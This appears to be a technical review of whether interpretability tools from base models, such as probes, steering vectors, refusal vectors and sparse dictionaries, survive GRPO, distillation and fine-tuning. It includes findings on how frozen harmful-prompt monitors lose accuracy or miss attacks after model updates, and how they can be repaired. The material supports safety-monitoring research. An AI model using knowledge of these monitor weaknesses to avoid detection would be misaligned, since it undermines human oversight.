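Some researchers have proposed that a single direction separates problems a model reasons through from questions it answers from memory, and one training method holds such a direction fixed throughout GRPO. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether GRPO changes the direction by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained with GRPO on grade-school math. The test used 200 math problems and 200 factual questions of similar length.

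At each of the 28 layers in each model, Nabi subtracted the average activation on factual questions from the average on math problems. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 and fell as low as 0.173 in the middle layers. The weights of probes fitted separately to the two models had nearly the same average similarity, 0.445. Yet the best probe had an AUC of 1.00 both before and after GRPO. Nabi concludes that reinforcement learning preserved the information but changed the direction that encodes it.

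The AUC of 1.00 after training was measured with a native probe. Nabi never applied the base model's probe to the GRPO model, so the study doesn't show that a frozen probe fails, and it might still work. If the native probe's d′ were 6, its AUC would be indistinguishable from 1. The round-cloud formula then gives the frozen probe a d′ of 2.7 and an AUC of 0.97 at a cosine of 0.453, and an AUC of 0.77 at the worst layer.

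It is also doubtful that the direction represents reasoning. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained separated the math problems from the trivia questions with an AUC of 0.991, because the two use different vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges this and says only that the direction separates these two groups of prompts.

The activations moved suspiciously far. For the same prompt, the two models' activations had an average cosine of only 0.49 at the last layer, whereas Tsatsos found at least 0.9998 for SimpleRL-Zoo. Nabi may have compared the GRPO-trained model with a different model from the one its training started from. Qwen publishes a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a post-trained one, Qwen3-0.6B, and Nabi refers to a "Qwen3-0.6B base model", which could mean either. If the GRPO run started from the post-trained model and the comparison used the pretrained one, much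 of the drift would come from Qwen's own post-training. Nabi also ran the base model in a custom implementation. Standard software normalizes the last layer's activations before returning them, so if the custom version skipped this step, the last layer would look different even if the weights were identical.

Comparing the two models' weights would quickly show whether they are as closely related as the study assumes. The frozen probe would be even easier to test, because Nabi saved both models' activations for all 400 prompts.

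## Whether steering vectors still change behavior

A steering vector depends on more of the network than a probe does, because it works only if later layers still respond to the added direction. In the best-documented case, a vector computed from a base model's activations causes backtracking in the distilled model trained from that base, but not in the base model. The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct, but most of it suggests that steering vectors still work. For refusal vectors, whether they still work seems to depend largely on the training method.

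### A backtracking vector from Llama-3.1-8B

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries something else. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model built from it.

The distilled model wrote chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers ran this text through both models, recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32, and computed a vector for each model:

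v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation over all sampled positions

The activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. Vectors built from these activations steered better than vectors built from the backtracking itself. This makes sense because an activation recorded at "Wait" mostly reflects that word, while one from a sentence earlier is more likely to contain whatever leads the model to write it.

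When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42°. That isn't unusual for this pair of models, since Tsatsos found the safety direction rotated by 35° between them.

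A rotation of this size needn't be a problem for steering, because the researcher can increase the steering strength, α. If only the component along the native vector matters, one unit of the base vector has the same effect as 0.74 units of the native one, and raising α by 35% compensates. The other component, 0.67 units in a perpendicular direction, may be harmless or may disturb the model.

Disturbing the model's activations did not by itself account for the effect. Adding the average activation, scaling activations up, and adding vectors for deduction or for setting up the problem all had much smaller effects. Random noise did increase the use of "wait" somewhat while the text stayed coherent, so almost any disturbance seems to make the distilled model write "wait" a little more often.

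Counting keywords is a rough measure of backtracking, and some of the increase under steering is probably extra use of the keyword without backtracking. GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength in this comparison. When the researchers read keyword sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking.

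### A shared direction with a new use

Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a direction the base model already had. When the base model processes the distilled model's reasoning, its activations differ at the points where the distilled model is about to backtrack, but this difference leads to backtracking only in the distilled model. A later layer seems to have started using the direction, the reverse of the invented example near the beginning, in which a later layer stopped using one.

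The base model's layer-10 vector doesn't simply promote the word "wait". The researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens it would favor if no further layers intervened, and found that it didn't favor "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favor these words, but they were worse at steering. Something after layer 10 must therefore turn the direction into hesitation. Features like the hesitation features that Hu and colleagues found with adapters in another distilled model could do this.

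The base model's failure to respond is weaker evidence than it seems that the distilled model uses the direction in a new way, because the vector could be changing the odds equally in both models. Suppose it multiplies the odds of "Wait" by 55 in each. If the distilled model would have written "Wait" with a probability of 1%, the probability rises to 36%. If the base model's probability was 0.001%, it rises to 0.05%, and a researcher counting words in the output would see no change. Comparing both models' next-token probabilities on a fixed passage, with and without the vector, would help to show whether the effect is equally strong.

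Under either explanation, a researcher who tried the vector on the base model first would have discarded it, even though it works on the reasoning model.

This only partly counts as reusing a base-model tool. The vector is in the base model's coordinates, but the text and labels came from the distilled model, so nobody could have made it before the distilled model existed. The experiment shows that the direction carries over, but not that a set of vectors prepared on the base model's own text would have included it.

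### Why the same direction is a poor detector

The base vector can cause backtracking, but its presence is not a reliable sign of it. Ward and colleagues measured how much of the vector was present at each token of the distilled model's reasoning. They found it almost everywhere, including where the model did not backtrack, yet it was sometimes absent when the model did. They suggest that it is one of several signals the model combines.

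A made-up example shows how such a direction can steer behavior well but be a poor detector of it. Suppose the model backtracks whenever three signals add up to more than 10, and the vector controls the first signal, which normally varies between 0 and 4. On a typical token the sum is 5, so adding 6 units of the vector makes the model backtrack almost anywhere, while adding 2 rarely has any effect. This fits the finding that the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The first signal is nearly useless for detecting backtracking, because it can be at its maximum of 4 when the model doesn't backtrack (the others are at 1 each, for a total of 6) and at 0 when it does (the others are at 6 each, for a total of 12).

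Backtracking is even harder to detect because it occurs in fewer than 2% of sentences. If a detector caught 80% of those sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only about 14% of the sentences it flagged would contain backtracking. Anyone who wants to monitor backtracking as well as induce it should probably train a separate probe.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Ward and colleagues studied one distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues compared training methods across nine pairs of base and reasoning models, using a method they call constructive model diffing. They tried to reproduce each reasoning model's performance by adding a few steering vectors to its base model, then measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this closed.

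They first build a taxonomy of reasoning steps from the small dictionaries mentioned earlier, which they fit to sentence-averaged activations from the reasoning model. The selected versions have only 5 to 15 features. A language model names each feature from example sentences, giving categories such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". Dictionaries this small are much more stable than large ones. When a dictionary was trained five times on a 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, 93% of features matched across runs on average. A person named that model's 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels, and 14 of the names at least partly agreed with those labels.

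Next, they train one vector per category. The reasoning model writes solutions to about 9,800 questions, and the base model reads them. Wherever the base model's top prediction differs from the token the reasoning model wrote, the dictionary assigns the position to a category c. The researchers then adjust the category's vector, and a small network that sets its strength, until the base model is more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. The change to the base model's activation h, a little over a third of the way through the network, is

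h → h + α(h, c)·v_c

The last part is gating. Both models read the answer so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the dictionary picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model predicts again with the vector for that category added. The score is

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

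For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of the MATH-500 problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 95.8%, and the hybrid solved 81.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the two models, or 60%. The recovery figures below are averages over three math benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | Kind | Average recovery | Tokens steered on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL-trained | 95% | 5.9% |
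| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL-trained | 81% | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL-trained | 62% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL-trained | 68% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | −2% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | −3% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 19% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 20% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Mixed | 20% | 22.7% |

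Recovery averages about 76% for the RL-trained models and 20% for QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average over two of the benchmarks. Including the third lowers it to about 8.5%. The fairest comparison is among the three 32B models, because they share a base model and outperform it by similar amounts. Among these, the RL-trained model's recovery is more than three times that of the other two.

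Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the method for two of the RL-trained models, the 1.5B and the 32B. The full version recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Picking categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the choice of vector clearly matters. This is better evidence than their argument that the hybrid steers too few tokens for the steering to supply the answers. Thirty steered tokens with 15 possible categories each could carry up to 117 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10.

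### "When" and "how"

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They reason that the taxonomies are about equally good for both kinds of model, so the difference in recovery must come from the vectors. If they're right, base-model tools should cover most of what an RL-trained model does.

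The first half of the conclusion has decent support. A few fixed vectors can't contain much mathematics, so most of the hybrid's mathematical ability must come from the base model. But the hybrid didn't learn "when", because it relies on the reasoning model at every token. Each disagreement between the two models also shows that the base model's first choice isn't what the reasoning model would write, which is useful information in itself.

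The second half is less certain, because distilled models differ more from their base models overall. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model's top token is often one to which the base model already gave a high probability. If the base model gives its own top token a probability of 45% and the reasoning model's 30%, a vector only has to close a gap of 0.4 between their scores. If the reasoning model's token has a probability of 0.05%, the gap is 6.8, and one of a dozen fixed vectors is much less likely to close it. Low recovery could therefore mean that distillation made many large changes, with no clean division between "when" and "how".

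In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze distilled and Qwen3 models and trained one fixed vector per layer to make each model imitate a teacher, which was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks. They did far worse with teachers that weren't RL-trained, and some runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the teacher's outputs and the student's. Vectors did about as well as retraining the whole model when that distance was small, but were the worst of the methods compared when it was large.

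Building a hybrid for a model fine-tuned on an RL-trained model's answers, like the one in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, could separate the two explanations, because such a model has had supervised training but has probably drifted little. High recovery would suggest that distance is what matters, while low recovery would suggest that supervised training changes the reasoning steps.

The distilled models' low scores may also come partly from the gating. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for about 99% of the steered tokens on MATH-500, so the hybrid effectively used only two vectors. In the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, the three most common categories accounted for only 58%. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the vectors differently might capture distillation better.

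Supervised training can also change behavior without creating new mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) takes the average difference between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and an SFT version of it, on prompts without any biasing cue, and adds that difference to the base model. This raises the rate at which the base model follows a biasing cue from 0.18 to about 0.87, while a random vector of similar size leaves it at about 0.18. A vector made from the base model alone, by putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt, raises the rate to between 0.53 and 0.62. Here the base model already had the mechanism and SFT mainly strengthened it, though following a cue is a much simpler behavior than reasoning.

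The hybrid results are only loosely relevant to whether existing base-model steering vectors work on a reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues optimized their vectors on the reasoning model's own tokens and added them to the base model. A frozen vector is moved the other way, from the base model to the reasoning model, and is usually computed by subtracting average activations. Optimized vectors can be much stronger. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two kinds on nine behaviors in 18 models. Trained vectors score 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for the best of six ready-made alternatives. The scores are nearly equal only for writing in bullet points.

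### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) trained steering vectors directly by reinforcement learning. They froze the model's weights, added one vector per layer at every token, and trained the vectors to earn more reward on math problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that means training about 100,000 numbers. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the weights, using the average score on six math benchmarks.

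| Model | Untrained, sampling | Untrained, likeliest token | Trained vectors, sampling | Full training, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors achieve about 97% of the full gain on Qwen and 96% on Llama when measured from the first column. That starting point is low because the untrained model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Always taking the most likely token would provide more than a third of the full gain on Qwen and two-thirds on Llama, with no training. When every version of the Qwen model takes the most likely token, the vectors' share of the gain falls to 84%, which is still large given how few numbers they contain.

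To see how the vectors work, Sinii and colleagues also trained them one layer at a time. On Qwen, a single vector in the best layer achieved about 87% of the full gain. One in the last layer achieved about half, even though no layers remain to process it and it can only raise the scores of certain tokens by a fixed amount. It mostly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. On Llama, the last-layer vector promoted "Step" and achieved only about a fifth of the full gain.

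A vector added in the second-to-last layer still passes through the last layer. On Qwen, skipping the last layer's attention preserved over half of the vector's gain. A single attention head supplied the rest by adding the same vector wherever it attended. Most of the effect therefore came through the MLP and the output scores, and the flow of information between tokens stayed the same. The model became more likely to write process words ("calculations" instead of "solution") and structural tokens such as newlines and the start of Python comments. On Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

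These results also suggest some caution about the high recoveries for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step, but gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. If one opening word can add 10 points to a Qwen model's score, some of the gap between base and reasoning models may come from how the answer starts. Testing the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt would show how much the vectors add beyond the effect of prompting.

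The vectors trained by Cai and colleagues point mostly in directions where activations vary little. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length lies within the top tenth of the principal components, compared with 10% for a random direction. This fits the earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning works partly through directions that barely affect CKA. Representing such directions also does little to reduce the squared error that a dictionary is trained to minimize.

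### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues then moved the trained vectors between models in the same family. In the table, 100% means the transferred vectors improved a model as much as vectors trained on that model did.

| Family | Base to instruct | Instruct to base | Base to math | Math to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% | 32% | 74% |
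| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% | – | – |

In all three families, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned model than in the reverse direction. Reusing base-model tools depends on the first direction. Transfer to the math models was worse, perhaps because their developers trained them on a lot of additional text. The worst result was between two descendants of the same base model, where vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less accurate (−34%).

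None of the models that received the vectors was a reasoning model. Good transfer may also have a shallow cause. A vector that helps by making answers start with "To" should work on any model that represents its output tokens similarly.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing whether ready-made vectors still work after reinforcement learning. They built a reflection vector from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a difference of averages, then subtracted it during generation to make the model reflect less. They also used the vector unchanged on DeepScaleR and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B (the *ProRL* model), both trained from that distilled model with further reinforcement learning.

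| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500, before and after steering | Reflection words per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8% → 78.4% | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% → 81.6% | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 72.6% → 81.2% | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The vector clearly still works in the RL-trained models. It removes 48% of the reflection words in Nemotron and 59% in DeepScaleR, compared with 73% in the original model. The effect might be weaker because the vector was built from a different model, or because reflection is harder to suppress in the RL-trained models. Zhuang and colleagues didn't build vectors from Nemotron or DeepScaleR, so we can't compare the reused vector with one built from each model. The vector's success in DeepScaleR, at least, isn't surprising, because that model's outputs differ little from a straight-line prediction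 based on the distilled model.

The accuracy gains are less informative than the word counts because answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reflects less is more likely to finish within that limit. Length limits strongly affect accuracy here, since the unsteered distilled model scored only 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that the usual way of building such vectors, by keyword, often picks out behavior the model doesn't reliably repeat. They took 541 places where a keyword suggested reflection or a change of approach, and had the model generate ten continuations from just before each one. In 54% of the places, the behavior never recurred. Only 36 places reproduced it at least 80% of the time, and a vector built from those 36 steered better than one built from all 541. A reused vector that performs poorly may therefore have been poor before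 it was transferred, and refitting it on the reasoning model with the same keywords wouldn't fix that.

Comparing a frozen vector's direction with a native one's can't replace a steering test, and a low cosine is a reason to test the vector rather than discard it. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors that brought a distilled model to 67.5% on a science benchmark. They then trained more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Two vectors can therefore have a cosine of zero and nearly the same effect. However, Sinii and colleagues found that perpendicular vectors didn't match the original at two middle layers of Qwen.

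### Refusal vectors

Safety researchers often want to steer refusal, and the training method makes a visible difference to how this works. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and ORPO, which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. They left out methods that train on a model's own attempts to keep the comparison more controlled, so the study doesn't cover RLVR.

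Each model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Every kind of training moved this direction away from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. If this holds for full-scale distillation, a refusal vector from a chat model may be a worse fit for a distilled reasoning model than for another chat model.

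The best layers for steering also changed. In Gemma, the refusal direction was largest, relative to the activations, in layers 27–31 after ordinary SFT and in layers 22–26 after SFT with reasoning. Steering toward refusal at those layers reduced successful attacks by 8 points in the first model and 18.8 points in the second. In both models, steering worked less well at the layers identified in a separate test as having the greatest causal effect on refusal. A vector moved between these two models without changing the layer might therefore have a much weaker effect, even if its direction were right.

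Side effects depended mainly on the model family. In Gemma, steering hardly affected general knowledge. In Llama, it quickly ruined the model:

| Steering strength | Llama after SFT | Llama after SFT with reasoning | Llama after ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are accuracy on 200 four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. At a strength of 10, the models evidently stopped giving usable answers. The version trained with reasoning tolerated a strength of 5 much better than the other two, so a strength that is safe for one model can be harmful in another with the same base.

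Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's main experiments measure how well each model can be steered, but they don't test whether one model's vector works in another. For reinforcement learning, the closest evidence comes from Elcock and colleagues, who measured the distance between average activations for refusal. That distance can't reveal a change in direction. Adding the original model's refusal vector to one of their RLVR models would be an easy way to test whether the vector still works.

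## How to check and repair a reused tool

Research so far doesn't support a general rule for when base-model tools keep working, so anyone who reuses one has to test it on the new model. The tests take little work, and a small repair often fixes a tool that fails. But most research on repairs concerns ordinary fine-tuning, and some repairs raise the usual scores more than they improve the tool.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

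*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on many updated versions of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered whether a prompt was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether it was truly unsafe or only sounded unsafe, and whether the stakes were high.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The other seven used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W in place and trains a small correction to it:

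W → W + AB

A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Three LoRA updates taught the model general instruction following, safe refusals and the removal of personal information. Three more were the same updates with the corrections merged into W, and the last (QLoRA) trained the safety correction on top of a quantized model. None of the twelve updates used reinforcement learning.

Each case in the table combines a model, a property, an update, a layer and one of five probes trained on different subsets of the data.

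| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The second and third rows aren't independent evidence, because merging a correction into the weights leaves the model mathematically the same. The probes failed in almost exactly the same cases, which confirms that the change in weights caused the failures, rather than how the model was run.

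Probes for personal information were the most fragile, losing at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for requests that only sound unsafe. Duan points out that two of the seven LoRA updates directly retrained how the model handles personal information. Those probes also started with the lowest AUC, about 0.85, so a smaller loss was enough to take them below 0.70.

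These losses are much larger than the ones Tsatsos found on distilled models, although those models had received far heavier training. A likely reason is that Duan's probes used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers, where Laubrock found that probes transfer worst. Duan also included layers that nobody would choose for a probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, averaged activations over the whole prompt and used the best layer. Their median loss after LoRA fine-tuning of a Mistral model was only about 0.009, but they used a different model and different data, which could also explain the smaller loss.

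The fine-tuned models had mostly kept the information. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Refitting may not always work as well after reinforcement learning. In the GRPO run on code that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, it recovered only about half of the performance the frozen probe had lost.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, before any test on the updated model. The predictor used information such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. For kinds of update it had never seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For an unseen model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. Such predictions could help someone with hundreds of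 probes decide which to test first, but they can't replace the test, especially after reinforcement learning, which was not in the predictor's training data.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If training has moved the information without destroying it, a probe may work again once its input is back in the old coordinates. Duan's repair, label-free realignment, runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models. If xᵢ is the old model's activation on prompt i and yᵢ is the new model's, the simplest version chooses a matrix A and an offset c to minimize

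sum of |Ayᵢ + c − xᵢ|²

The old probe takes Ay + c as input instead of y. The same map works for every probe at that layer and requires no labeled data, but the old model must still be available.

Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. It worked in all 111 by a lenient standard, which required a probe only to regain half of its lost AUC or end above 0.70. Probes for personal information did much better than that. The frozen probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best realigned AUCs were between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on pairing each old activation with the right new one.

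A little algebra shows what realignment can't do:

w·(Ay + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·y + (w·c + b)

A realigned probe is still a linear probe on the new model. Realignment needs no labels, but the resulting probe can't beat the best linear probe that could be trained with them. If a good probe trained directly on the new model also does worse than the original probe did on the base model, realignment can't close the whole gap.

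The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from concurrent work that Shire and Kim describe. That work tracked frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment closed much of this gap, but realigned probes sometimes leveled off below the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one.

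### When a better fit gives a worse probe

Alpman and Altun (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that choosing the map that best reproduces the old activations can be a mistake. They moved probes between six models from four families, which is harder than moving them between two versions of one model, and fitted each map on 600 unlabeled sentences.

Their best map was a pure rotation, known as orthogonal Procrustes. With the centered old activations in the rows of X and the new ones in the rows of Y, it has a direct solution:

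YᵀX = UΣVᵀ (singular value decomposition)

R = UVᵀ

R is the rotation that brings YR closest to X. Five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks, reproduced activations on held-out sentences better, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But the probes did worse with them, with a median AUC over four tasks of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Fitting the maps on 20,000 sentences didn't change the ranking.

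A map fitted by ridge regression can have a small total error and still distort what a probe reads, because the penalty on large entries in the map shrinks directions in which the activations vary little. If the two models' activations are identical, the correct map leaves them unchanged. Ridge regression with a penalty of 100 instead multiplies each component by S/(S + 100), where S is the sum of the component's squared values over all the sentences. A component with S = 10,000 keeps 99% of its value, while one with S = 25 keeps only 20%. The total squared error is under 0.2%, but a probe that needs both components equally now reads mostly the first. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents this shrinkage because rotations preserve lengths.

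Real probes depend on low-variance directions. In Alpman and Altun's data, the top quarter of directions contained 97% of the variance on ordinary text, but about 40% of the squared weight of a probe trained on math problems lay outside that quarter. This could matter a lot for reasoning models, because Cai and colleagues' vectors for imitating RL-trained models pointed mostly in low-variance directions.

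This doesn't contradict Duan's results, because two versions of one model already share most of their coordinates. But it means a map's fit to unlabeled text is poor evidence that the repair worked, so the repaired probe needs to be tested separately on labeled examples.

Someone with labeled examples may not need a map. Alpman and Altun's transferred probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the new model with at most 4 labels for unsafe requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for a task based on math problems. They recommend retraining on the new model whenever the original labeled texts are available.

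Transfer was also much worse when the label described the model's behavior instead of the text. Logistic probes for whether a model would change its answer to match the user's bias had an AUC of 0.82 on their own model but 0.62 after transfer. The models often differed in which prompts would change their answers, so some of the transferred labels were wrong for the new model. A base model and the reasoning model trained from it may differ in the same way, and no map between them can correct the wrong labels.

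Similar maps can transfer other tools. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with an offset between smaller and larger models, and used them to transfer dictionaries, probes and steering vectors. Starting from a small model's dictionary reduced the compute needed to train one for a larger model by up to 50%. They fitted the maps only on general internet text, and only between models of the same family with the same tokenizer. Steering is probably the least reliable use, since the new model also has to respond to the vector. Alpman and Altun's preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or weights back into a model failed the criteria they had set in advance.

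### Resetting the threshold

A probe can become unusable as an alarm after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then updated the model. When they replaced the Mistral-7B base model with its chat version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.006.

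A modest shift in scores can sharply raise the false positive rate. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 15% of benign scores, while AUC stays the same.

Scores can also fall. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, although AUC fell by only 0.004. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising extra false alarms because users are unlikely to notice the misses.

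The model updates Shire and Kim studied include separate post-training stages of two open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, whose last stage was RLVR. For each stage, they trained a new probe on the checkpoint before it and applied that probe to the checkpoint after it.

| Step | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
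| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to RLVR | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO to RLVR | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% |

The two RLVR steps hardly affected the false-alarm rates, but these are chat models after a final round of RLVR, and they don't reason at length. The jump at OLMo 2's first step may be partly due to the prompts, which changed from raw text to a chat format at the same time.

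To repair a threshold, a researcher scores a stored set of benign prompts with the new model and picks the value that flags the desired share. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, where the old threshold had usually failed, this brought false alarms back to within 4% of the target on average. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold, so chance can easily move a single estimate by 30%, and a larger set is better because it reduces this error.

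The benign prompts also have to resemble those the probe will be used on. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from one dataset, their transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in another. Native probes flagged 27%, so the choice of prompts caused most of the problem. For a probe used on chains of thought, the benign set should consist of chains of thought.

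Choosing a new threshold can correct a probe's false-alarm rate, but it can't restore lost accuracy. Across all of Duan's updates, the median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUC, but the share of harmful prompts it could catch at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The threshold still needs to be reset after realignment. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. When they used a rotation instead, it was off by that much in 13 of them.

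### Repairing a dictionary

A dictionary is harder to repair than a probe because it has thousands of features whose labels researchers want to keep. The simplest method is to briefly continue training the old dictionary on the new model's activations. In the ReasonScore study, the base model's dictionary had matches for more than half of the distilled model's reasoning features after this training.

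*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows how this repair can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Gupte, Cai and colleagues trained two base models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model. Control models received the same amount of training on real text. The experiment can't replace a study of reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own outputs but rewards the good ones. Here, nothing selected good text, and the models got worse. By the last round, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times the control's.

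The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models worse with each round, except at an early layer of Gemma, where little changed. Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of the difference in reconstruction between these models and the controls.

Gupte and colleagues then tested whether single features were still useful, using sparse probing. For each of 35 classification tasks, such as recognizing a text's language or topic, they took the one, two or five features whose activity differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on those alone. In Pythia, these classifiers still did worse than the control's after the dictionary was fine-tuned. A classifier that used every feature did about as well as the control's, so the information was still there but spread over more features. In Gemma, fine-tuning restored most of the lost sparse-probing performance.

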